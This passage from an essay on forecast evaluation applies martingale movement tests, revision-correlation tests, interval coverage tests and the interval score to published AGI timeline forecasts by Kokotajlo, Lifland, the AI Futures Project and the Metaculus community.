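This is weak evidence against her. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, show that the sum of movement so far and remaining uncertainty is a martingale. Her sum began at 0.25 and is now 0.525. By Doob's inequality, a consistent forecaster's sum could have as much as a 48% chance of ever getting that high. Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement above about 2.07 from a 50% start has less than a 5% chance, and their numerical work suggests that the true threshold is nearer 1.31. Her forecasts would have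 to move several times as much before her record alone counted against her.

A forecaster who moves very little is even harder to fault. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. While he avoids one, a consistent observer's probability that he will win rises in tiny steps whose squares add up to almost zero. Forecasts of a milestone that could arrive in any year can move in similarly small steps. A forecaster whose probability of arrival by 2040 falls by a few points a year may be stubborn, or she may be updating consistently as each year passes without the milestone.

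The test needs probabilities, but many published records contain only central dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could plausibly come from some consistent forecaster. She might have given a tiny chance to an enormous outcome, which would allow her expectation to swing back and forth. A list of dates alone therefore can't show that a forecaster moved too much. If she also states her variance, the test can be applied, because the expected squared movement in her mean must equal the expected fall in her variance.

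A forecaster who publishes whole curves gives readers much more to test. Foster and Stine fix a threshold at some percentile of the first forecast and track the probability that later forecasts place below it. If the threshold is the 90th percentile, expected movement over the whole life of the forecast is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A drop from 90% to 10%, the smallest that non-overlap requires, produces movement of 0.64 in one step.

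In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) avoid picking a threshold. They draw a random date from each new forecast and find its percentile in the previous forecast. For the last percentile, they use the date the event happened. If the sequence is calibrated, these percentiles are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they cluster near one end, the forecasts have been shifting more in one direction than the earlier forecasts allowed.

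The movement test has revealed modest errors in real forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%, which would take an implausible amount of reporting error to explain. These forecasters changed their minds too much, but the excess was far too small to make most of their revisions unjustified. An algorithm that forecast baseball games moved about 7% too little.

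### Revisions that predict the next revision

A forecaster can also move too slowly. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed testing for this by checking whether past revisions predict later ones. They shouldn't, because a consistent forecaster expects her next revision to be zero on average, whatever the last one was. If a five-point rise in her probability last month predicts a further rise on average, she should have raised it more last month.

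Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions were positively correlated, so a forecast that had gone up tended to go up again. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984), Nordhaus and Durlauf had earlier examined about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus. They found that forecasters absorbed shocks slowly, in a pattern that suggested they disliked large, rapid changes.

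Wilkinson and Ferro model such a person as always publishing the midpoint between their last published forecast and their current best estimate. Suppose the news justifies moving a mean arrival date from 2035 to 2031. This forecaster publishes 2033, then 2032, then mid-2031, without learning anything new after the first announcement. Each revision looks moderate, and the ranges around them might always overlap. Moving straight to 2031 would have looked more erratic, but it would have given readers a better forecast from the start.

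Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in betting and financial markets, that people revised their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. If AI forecasters behave similarly, they will overreact to minor benchmark results and then respond too slowly when something important happens. Averaging all their revisions together would partly cancel the two errors.

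Nordhaus's test can mislead when the event has no fixed date. The forecaster with a constant 6.7% yearly chance moves her median one year later every year, and her probability of arrival by the original median date falls from 50% to 46%, 43% and then 38% over three years. Every revision has the same sign, even though she isn't smoothing her forecasts. The large upward jump that would balance these falls happens only when the milestone arrives, so it can't appear in the record before then. Before treating a run of small delays as evidence of slow updating, a reader should work out how much delay to expect simply because the milestone hasn't arrived yet.

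### What the tests assume

The martingale proof assumed a complete list of the reports the forecaster might receive. But real forecasters also find mistakes in their models and think of considerations that the list left out. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave later dates than its predecessor partly because the group had changed its assumptions about how AI research works. A physician who commented on the December model approved of this, comparing it to the way clinical risk models improve through better reasoning about mechanisms as well as data from more patients.

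Carlsmith raises this point against his own argument. Someone who is asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10⁵⁰ and then, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. Taken literally, her first answer implies that she should have given less than a one-in-a-billion chance to such a revision. But she never had a considered distribution over her future answers. Carlsmith says much the same about his 5% estimate, which he more than doubled soon after publishing it. By the 1/x rule, he should have thought that change less than 50% likely. He writes that perhaps the evidence justified it, but perhaps he was simply wrong, in which case it is best to say "oops" and change the estimate.

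He is right that a forecaster who has found a serious error should correct it in full. Holding back to protect her record would add the fault that Nordhaus found. But the objection is a poor defence of the old range. Forecasters know from experience that their models contain errors they can't identify, and an all-things-considered forecast should be wide enough to allow for them. If a new idea moves a forecaster's estimate well outside her earlier 80% interval, that interval was probably too narrow, even if she reasoned well both times about everything she had in mind.

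The tests also need more data than one forecaster's record on one question usually provides. Without the bell-curve assumption, a single case of non-overlap would be surprising at the usual 5% level only for intervals of slightly more than 95%, which few people publish. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who gave every new signal 20% too much weight. The movement test detected this 10% of the time with 10 series of forecasts, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. The 10% rate was barely higher than the test's false-positive rate for a consistent forecaster. A simple test for correlated revisions detected the error only 14% of the time with 100 series, though Augenblick and Rabin expect it to do better against people who overreact and then quickly correct themselves.

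Random noise in the stated probabilities makes short records even harder to interpret. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how AI could go well and on others the case for disaster sounds oddly specific. If a forecaster's answers vary randomly by about 5 percentage points, each revision adds 0.005 of excess movement on average. After 50 updates, the excess is 0.25, as much movement as a consistent forecaster starting at 50% should produce in total. Frequent updaters will therefore look worse than people who publish once a year, even if their underlying views are equally sound.

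Pooling one person's forecasts across many questions is a partial remedy. Among the geopolitical forecasters who answered more than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Excess movement seems to be a lasting habit, so someone's record on elections or chip exports could indicate how much of it is likely in her AGI forecasts. Pooling many people's forecasts of the same AI milestone helps much less because they all react to the same news, so ten forecasters who move together after one surprising model release provide closer to one test than ten.

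A crowd's average forecast can fail these tests even when every member is consistent. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a milestone a 50% chance. In January Ana learns something that justifies 80%, and their average rises to 65%. In February she tells Ben, who also moves to 80%, and the average rises to 80%. This looks like the smoothing that Nordhaus found, although Ana and Ben each updated fully as soon as they heard the news. An average can also move because people join or leave. A run of revisions in one direction by Metaculus or a survey panel is therefore weaker evidence of poor reasoning than the same run from Kokotajlo or Lifland.

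Some crowds pass this test. Augenblick and Rabin examined prices for more than 286,000 sporting events on Betfair, a betting exchange, and treated each price as a probability. After they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by less than 5%. Traders can profit immediately from a price that is slow to move, but members of a survey panel can't, so their average forecast may take months to reflect what some of them already know.

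## Two long records of revised AI forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, starting in 2018 for Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland. Metaculus has a record of forecasts from 2020 onward on a question that has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. In both records, the predicted dates first became much earlier, then shifted later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier again in 2026, most sharply in November.

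### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

The table below combines the AI Futures Project's history with its three updates from 2026. AGI here means TED-AI unless the table gives another milestone, and a dash means the history has no new figure.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – | Earliest figure, converted from a 30% chance by 2040 | – |
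| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – | No reason on record | – |
| Nov 2020 | 2030 | – | No reason on record; he was dating a "point of no return" | Altered milestone |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | No reason on record for Kokotajlo; Lifland's earliest figure | – |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two benchmarks | New evidence |
| Dec 2022 | 2027 | – | No reason on record; he had recently joined OpenAI | – |
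| Jan 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland doesn't remember exactly; probably fast progress, such as GPT-4 | New evidence |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner | Other people's views |
| Dec 2024 | – | 2032 | Early versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model; high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering | New model, new evidence |
| Feb 2025 | 2028 | – | An argument from the same model; slower gains from pretraining | New model, new evidence |
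| Apr 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The finished model gave superhuman coders in 2027 or 2028 | New model |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence of AI tools slowing programmers down | Corrected model, new evidence |
| Aug 2025 | end of 2029 | – | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt | Other people's views |
| Nov 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from the AI Futures Model | New evidence; corrected model |
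| Jan 2026 | Dec 2030 | Jan 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model | Corrected model |
| Apr 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons; better coding agents | New evidence |
| Aug 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | New ways to forecast coding automation; an assumption of the fastest feasible pace | New model, altered conditions |
| Nov 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress | New evidence |

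The April 2026 dates are approximate because the update said only that both medians had moved about 1.5 years earlier.

Kokotajlo's move from 2050 to 2030 in less than a year is one of the hardest to interpret. The older date is a guess based on a single probability. The newer one comes from his remark that there was about a 50% chance of reaching the "point of no return" by 2030, which could come before or after AGI. His November 2023 entry uses a different milestone, the automation of 99% of the jobs that people could then do fully remotely.

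Most of the delay in 2025 came from rebuilding the model. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which announced the new model, the group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The old and new models' dates for superhuman coders differed by five years, and the group attributed only about 0.6 years of that to time horizons having grown more slowly than expected. Kokotajlo wrote that the new model conflicted with his intuition that automated coding was less than five years away, but he mostly went with the model.

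New evidence played a larger part in the April 2026 revisions. The AI Futures Project had previously estimated that METR's time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This reduction removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

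Most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland comes from their different estimates of the horizon that automated coding requires, which nobody has measured. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland started with Kokotajlo's settings and replaced them with his own one at a time. Lengthening the current doubling time to 4.5 months moved the AC date back four months, from June to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from 1 year to 125 years then moved it back another fourteen months, to December 2029, which is almost exactly the date that Lifland's own settings give.

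Another commenter objected that AC is a vague milestone. The commenter argued that no company will ever face the choice that defines it, so Kokotajlo and Lifland might disagree about whether it had arrived. Someone replying for the group agreed that this was a weakness but said that every alternative they had considered seemed worse.

In August 2026 the group changed both its methods and its assumptions. Instead of time horizons, it had begun to prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the excess over 1x was doubling every five months, and that AC would require 20x. For the excess to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His final median moved from mid-2028 in April to November 2027, and Lifland's moved from mid-2030 to January 2030.

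The August forecasts also assumed the fastest technically feasible pace, which may explain some of the slight movement that month. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 models similarly excluded wars, pandemics, serious supply disruptions, and government or self-imposed slowdowns, but the authors then adjusted their final forecasts for geopolitics and the economy.

### Errors that a model's range leaves out

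In June 2025, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the original *AI 2027* timelines model. He mainly criticized an assumption about how time horizons grow. The model started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be "superexponential", meaning each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

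Those shrinking intervals form a geometric series with a finite sum:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When one Reddit user reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for superhuman coders was still 2026. The required horizon also has little effect on the date. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. On this curve, the horizon reaches six weeks after about 29 months and ten years after about 37, so a requirement 80 times as long adds less than eight months. With steady doublings, it would add more than two years.

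The doubling time varied between simulations, but the 10% figure and the 15-minute starting point did not. A model's range includes only the uncertainty its builders put into it, so running more simulations could not have shown that the curve was a poor choice. It also could not have revealed a bug in the code for AI's effect on research speed. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast by the time of superhuman coders, the halfway value was meant to be 1.87, but the program used 3.06. The AI Futures Project later estimated that the bug had shifted the model's median by about nine months.

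Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal for finding several mistakes and paid him a $500 bounty. They defended the model's basic structure, arguing that it is better to estimate important parts of the problem that lack good data than to leave them out. They called their model the least bad one available. They originally wrote in their reply that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, but Lifland later added that it plausibly would. In July, he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, giving corrections to the model as one of two reasons.

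Lifland had also revised the model in May in response to earlier feedback:

| Lifland's model of superhuman coders | April 2025 median (80% interval) | May 2025 median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2029 (2026–2052) |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026–2095) |

Both new medians were inside the old intervals. Those intervals made no allowance for the errors behind the revisions, but they were wide because other inputs were very uncertain. That width did not reduce the errors' effect on the medians. By December, the AI Futures Model gave only a 9% chance that superhuman coders would arrive before the first model's median date.

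Lifland had expected this kind of trouble, which is partly why his own April 2025 median was later than either model's. In December he was glad he had adjusted, since 2030 then looked closer to the truth than the model's December 2028. But he was comparing one forecast with another, and the forecasts have since moved back towards the original dates. If superhuman coders arrive in 2027 or 2028, the flawed model's forecast will have been more accurate than its replacement's.

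### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months after the August forecasts, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI progress had been about 1.7 times its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues write that even the most aggressive model distribution behind those forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large in November. They tried to work out why the model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

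The surprise counts less against the model because the 1.7x figure is derived from a rough estimate rather than observed. METR estimated a twofold acceleration (plausibly 1.3x to 3x) and attributed "perhaps ≈80%" of it to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be about 1.2x if the total acceleration were 1.3x, and about 2.4x if it were 3x.

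A rough calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose a forecaster had a lognormal distribution for the true speedup, with a median of 1.25x and a 4% chance of at least 1.7x. If METR's range is an 80% interval for measurement error, the chance of an estimate of 1.7x or more was about 16%, so that result is only mildly surprising. Updating the forecast on a 1.7x estimate with Bayes' rule would raise the median only to about 1.4x.

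This calculation could be too cautious. METR described its conclusions as subjective, so its range may already reflect its scepticism, and discounting the estimate again would count it twice. METR also had several kinds of evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Interviews and staff surveys also pointed to roughly a doubling, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But outsiders can't check the case properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

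METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks. Naam criticizes benchmarks built on such tasks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and he extends the criticism to the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts.

The authors estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways. When they kept only the simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speedup in May moved the median later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x over those months is slower than in most simulations that reach 1.7x. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors all concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

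Lifland's SAR median had been about 2030. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance before 2029.

The update's "35–65%" for TED-AI before 2028 means that its authors' individual probabilities ranged from about 35% to about 65%. It isn't an interval for the arrival date or a measure of any one author's uncertainty about the probability. The author at 65% has a median arrival date before 2028, and the author at 35% has a later one. A newspaper report of "about 50%" might not match any author's forecast.

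Mowshowitz thought the shift was in the right direction but overdue. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He suggested that people who updated a lot in November had probably failed to update earlier.

### Testing the two men's revisions

Complete 80% intervals are available for only some of the forecasts:

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
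|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2026 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AC | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | AC | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Kokotajlo, before November 2026 | TED-AI | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AC | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |

Lifland's three intervals all overlap. His AC median moved 2.5 years earlier between December and August, but the early end of his AC interval, the 10th percentile, barely changed. His intervals were almost certain to overlap because the late end was beyond 2050 each time. A new AC interval could have fallen entirely before his December one only if he had become 90% sure that AC would arrive by mid-2027.

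Kokotajlo's August interval for AC is much narrower, at a little over three years. It still overlaps his December forecast, because the December interval must include its own median of late 2029. (One posted version of the December announcement has him choosing 2030 instead, but the same version gives a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, so the old range began early enough to overlap anyway.)

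The November shift also passes, at least for Kokotajlo's TED-AI forecast, because his old and new intervals overlap. His earlier interval began in 2027 and ran past 2050. No author gave TED-AI more than about a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so every author's new 90th percentile must be in 2028 or later. Lifland's TED-AI intervals almost certainly overlap too, because his forecasts have had long tails.

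Changes in the probability of a fixed event are more revealing. In August, Lifland's percentiles for AC implied roughly a 20% chance that it would arrive before 2028. SAR comes after AC in the group's model, so his probability of SAR before 2028 was presumably no higher. In November he thought SAR would more likely than not arrive by then. A consistent forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance should expect at most a 40% chance of ever raising it to 50%, so a change like this is unremarkable as a single revision. But it adds 0.18 of excess movement, because his probability rose a lot and he became less certain about the event.

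Kokotajlo's record allows a slightly longer calculation for AGI before 2029. His April 2025 median of 2028 implies a probability of roughly 50%. Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's later curve by presidential term gives 28%. One author gave 65% for TED-AI before 2028. If that was Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, his November probability of AGI before 2029 is at least 65%.

| Revision | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
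|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 28% | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 28% to 65% | 0.137 | −0.026 | 0.163 |
| Total | 0.185 | 0.023 | 0.163 |

These figures don't show that he has moved too much. His movement plus his remaining uncertainty is 0.41, compared with 0.25 at the start, but by Doob's inequality a consistent forecaster's total could reach that level with a probability of up to 61%. Raising his last probability to 80% would lower that limit only to 52%. The three probabilities also leave out any movement between them, and the April 2025 date came from a statement about the intelligence explosion.

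The direction of the revisions is a little more suspicious. Each man has made ten revisions since his first recorded forecast, leaving out Kokotajlo's change between August and November 2025, which may only reflect rounding. In each record, seven of the nine revisions after the first went in the same direction as the one before. If each direction were a coin toss, a record would have seven or more matches out of nine 9% of the time.

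We would expect this pattern from forecasters who take in news too slowly, and it fits Mowshowitz's complaint. But the two records are closer to one piece of evidence than two, since the men work together and react to the same news. Some movement to later dates is normal while a milestone fails to arrive, but that can't explain the long runs of revisions to earlier dates, so Nordhaus's explanation of slow updating deserves more weight for those runs. The forecasters also compiled the history themselves afterwards, mostly from occasions when they happened to say something.

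### The Metaculus community

Metaculus's AGI series is harder to test because so few of its percentiles appear in published accounts. 80,000 Hours gives enough to reconstruct these:

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2070 |
| Early 2025 | 2027 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |

The 2020 date comes from a statement that AGI was then 50 years away. 80,000 Hours calls this figure a median in its text and a mean in its chart caption, and the two could differ by decades if the distribution has a long tail. The early 2025 row is based on 80,000 Hours' remark that both figures rose by two years over the following year. The February 2026 forecast predates METR's report, so it is not the community's current view.

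The middle 50% intervals for early 2025 and February 2026 overlap, whatever their upper quartiles are. The older one covers at least 2027 to 2031 and the newer one at least 2029 to 2033, so they share at least the period from 2029 to 2031.

Whether the 50% intervals from 2020 and early 2025 overlap depends on the shape of the curves. If the 2020 forecast was lognormal with quartiles at half and double the median wait, its interval began in about 2045. A lognormal curve through the early 2025 figures has its upper quartile in about 2042. The intervals would then be a few years apart, but they would overlap if the 2020 forecast were slightly wider. A gap between 50% intervals would not be very surprising, since a consistent forecaster can expect one with a probability of up to one in three in each direction. On the same assumed 2020 curve, the probability of AGI by 2031 rose from about 7% to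 50% in early 2025. A consistent forecaster should have given such a rise at most a one-in-seven chance.

Roughly half of the two-year delay during 2025 could have come from a year passing without AGI. Fitting a lognormal curve to the early 2025 figures and then ruling out arrival in the first year moves the median about 14 months later and the lower quartile about 10 months later. The true effect was probably smaller, because the curve gives AGI a 9% chance of arriving in that first year, which seems high for a question that requires general robotic abilities.

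The robotics requirement also makes it risky to compare this series with Kokotajlo's or Lifland's, because slow progress on robots could push the Metaculus date later even while AI research was being rapidly automated. 80,000 Hours points out that the question is too easy in other ways, since it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights. An AI could meet its conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

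The main obstacle to reading the series as a record of people changing their minds is that the crowd itself changes. Nearly 2,000 responses have accumulated over several years, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who answer are unusually interested in AI. Other groups' answers to the same question show how much the makeup of the crowd could matter. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had followed AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If the Metaculus crowd gradually came to resemble Samotsvety more than the superforecasters, its date could have moved years earlier without anyone revising a forecast.

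## Tests of whether ranges are calibrated

If a forecaster never revises her ranges, tests of revisions can't show whether they are badly wrong. Readers can judge the ranges themselves only by comparing many of them with outcomes. The methods come mostly from weather forecasting, banking and medicine, where forecasters can check thousands of forecasts. AI forecasters can check far fewer, so the same tests are much weaker for them.

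### Counting hits

The simplest test counts how many of a forecaster's intervals contain the true value. Suppose she has published ten 90% intervals and six of them do. If she is calibrated and the questions are independent, each interval has a 10% chance of missing, and the probability of exactly k misses is

C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k intervals miss. Adding this up for four or more misses gives 1.3%. Six hits out of ten is therefore fairly strong evidence that her ranges are too narrow.

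A better count is much weaker evidence that her ranges are good. Suppose a reader decides in advance to fail anyone with six hits or fewer. A forecaster whose "90%" intervals really contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 35% chance of failing, so the test misses her about two times in three. More questions help, though slowly if the fault is modest:

| Number of 90% intervals | Misses needed to fail | Chance of failing if true coverage is 90% | If it is 80% | If it is 70% |
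|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 12% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 37% | 76% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 56% | 96% |

Ranges that are too wide are even harder to detect. A forecaster whose 90% ranges are calibrated has a 35% chance of hitting all ten outcomes, and the chance of an unbroken run of hits doesn't fall below the usual 5% threshold until the run reaches 29.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a coverage test for any number of intervals at any level. If x of n intervals miss, m is the observed miss rate x/n and a is the stated one, the test statistic is

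2 × [x ln(m/a) + (n − x) ln((1 − m)/(1 − a))]

The statistic is zero when the observed and stated miss rates agree, and grows as they move apart. With plenty of data, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time for a calibrated forecaster. Four misses in ten 90% intervals give 6.2, which has a probability of about 1.3%, close to the exact calculation. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, also gives a simpler statistic, the number of standard deviations between the observed and stated rates. Here that is 3.2, for which the normal distribution gives a probability below 0.1%, which is far too small. With so few questions, the exact binomial sum is safer than either approximation.

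Kupiec designed his test for banks, which report a loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of trading days. Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that a year of daily data gives only a 65% chance of detecting a bank whose losses exceed the reported figure on 3% of days. Two years of data raise this to about 90%. In simulations of 250 trading days in Lopez (1998), *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, the coverage test rejected seven faulty risk models at rates between 5% and 82%. It would reject a perfect model 5% of the time. Passing with only fifteen settled questions is therefore very weak evidence that an AI forecaster's ranges are calibrated.

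### Misses that come together

A forecaster can have exactly the right coverage and still make an obvious mistake. Suppose she publishes twenty 80% intervals, learning each outcome before she publishes the next, and her only four misses come in a row. Her coverage is 80%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. But if the four misses fell at random, they would be consecutive in only 17 of the 4,845 possible arrangements, or 0.35% of the time.

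Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work had tested only overall coverage. His test for clustering compares how often a miss follows a miss with how often a miss follows a hit. In the example, these rates are three in four and one in fifteen, which gives a test statistic of 7.7, above the 3.84 threshold. His joint test adds this statistic to Kupiec's and uses a threshold of 5.99.

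Clustered misses count against a forecaster because she could have learned from the first one. In *Testing interval forecasts*, Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011) state the underlying requirement that a range's chance of missing should equal the stated rate, given what the forecaster knew when she published it. After two misses in a row, she should have moved or widened her next range to bring its chance of missing back to that rate.

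This reasoning doesn't apply to intervals published on the same day. Someone who answers ten questions in December about next year's AI benchmarks, revenue and coding tools can't use the first miss to correct the other nine. The outcomes also all depend on the pace of AI progress. If it is much faster than she expects, many of her ranges will miss in the same direction, even if she is calibrated.

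Suppose that in one year out of five, a surprise gives each of a forecaster's ten 90% intervals a 40% chance of missing, while in ordinary years each has a 2.5% chance. Her overall miss rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%, as it should be for 90% intervals. But her chance of four or more misses out of ten is 12%, about ten times the 1.3% for independent questions, so a reader who ignored the shared cause would judge her miscalibrated far too often.

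If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ between their misses, n questions measure coverage about as precisely as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In this example ρ is 0.25, so ten questions are worth about three and a hundred are worth fewer than four. Asking more questions about the same year of AI progress soon adds almost nothing. Lenders face the same problem, because a recession makes many borrowers default at once, and *Validation of Default Probabilities* reports that tests which ignore such correlation can reject forecasts that are performing well.

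How we judge AI forecasters' overall record depends on how much correlation we allow for between their misses. Scott Alexander discussed forecasting with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that some experts see no special problem in forecasters having underestimated AI progress for years. They think it may be "one big correlated failure", and that forecasters should expect their record to return to normal. That would be a good excuse for one batch of simultaneous misses, but it is a weaker one for misses in successive years, because by the second year forecasters had seen the results of the first. Christoffersen's argument about learning from a miss therefore applies from one batch to the next, though not to the questions within a batch.

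### The interval score

Coverage is also easy to fake. A forecaster can get exactly 90% coverage from ten 90% intervals by publishing nine that cover all possible dates and one that is certain to miss, such as noon on 1 January 1900. Her coverage would be perfect, but her intervals would give readers no information about when the events will happen.

Even honest statisticians can produce ranges that pass a coverage test but are useless when the user most needs them. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) compared three ways of producing 95% intervals for a simulated series whose uncertainty changed from step to step. Over 100,000 forecasts, all three covered the truth very close to 95% of the time. The first used the correct uncertainty at each step, and the second gave the same range every time. The third used a formula that minimised average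 width. Its intervals were the narrowest on average, at 3.79 units against 4.00 for the first method, but they shrank to a single point exactly when the outcome was most uncertain.

The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend, penalises both width and misses. If an interval leaves a total probability of α outside it, then

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses

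and a lower score is better. (Gneiting and Raftery reverse the sign, as older work often does, so that higher is better.) In their comparison, the correct method averaged 9.55, the shrinking one 10.64 and the constant one 16.09.

An 80% interval has an α of 0.2, so each year by which the range misses the outcome adds ten points to the score. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2027. A range of 2028–2040 scores 12 for its width and 10 for missing by a year, a total of 22. A range of 2026–2030 contains the outcome and scores 4. If the milestone had arrived in 2035, the first range would have scored 12 and the second 4 + 10 × 5 = 54.

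The interval score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her honest range. If she moves the early end of her 80% range one day earlier, the extra width always worsens her score by one day, but the penalty for a miss falls by ten days if the milestone arrives before the range begins. The move improves her expected score only while she gives such an early arrival a probability above 10%. Her best early end is therefore her 10th percentile, and by the same reasoning her best late end is her 90th.

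In general, let F be her cumulative curve, L the early end and U the late end. The expected score changes with L at a rate of (2/α) × F(L) − 1, and with U at a rate of 1 − (2/α) × (1 − F(U)). The first rate is zero when F(L) = α/2, and the second when F(U) = 1 − α/2. Both rates go from negative to positive at those points, so the expected score is lowest there.

The lognormal forecaster from earlier, whose median wait is 8 years, can use this to see what bluffing would cost her. By her own beliefs, these are the scores she should expect from three ranges that she might label "80%":

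| Range she publishes as 80% | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her real 50% interval, 4 to 16 years | 12 | 50.5 | 62.5 |
| Her real 80% interval, 2.1 to 30 years | 27.7 | 25.1 | 52.8 |
| Her real 95% interval, 1.1 to 60 years | 58.9 | 8.9 | 67.8 |

Pretending to be surer than she is costs her about ten points, and excessive caution costs fifteen.

The score penalizes a five-year miss equally on a forecast for 2030 and on one for 2080, so a few distant questions can dominate an average. Scoring the logarithm of the wait reduces this problem. The score remains proper because percentiles can be scored on any scale that preserves the order of dates, as *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) explains. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that average scores are directly comparable only when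 both forecasters answered the same questions. Otherwise, someone who forecasts only next month's benchmark results will appear much more skilled than someone who forecasts AGI.

Some published forecasts cannot be properly scored, even once the outcome is known. Taggart and colleagues note that this is true of the mode, or most likely date, because no general scoring method ensures that a forecaster always does best by reporting the date she considers most likely. The 2027 in *AI 2027* therefore cannot be properly scored as a most likely year, though its authors' medians from the same month can be.

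### Scoring the whole curve

The probability integral transform uses a forecaster's whole probability curve, while an interval uses only two points on it. The transform is the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell. If a forecaster gave a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the date it actually arrived, the value is 0.30.

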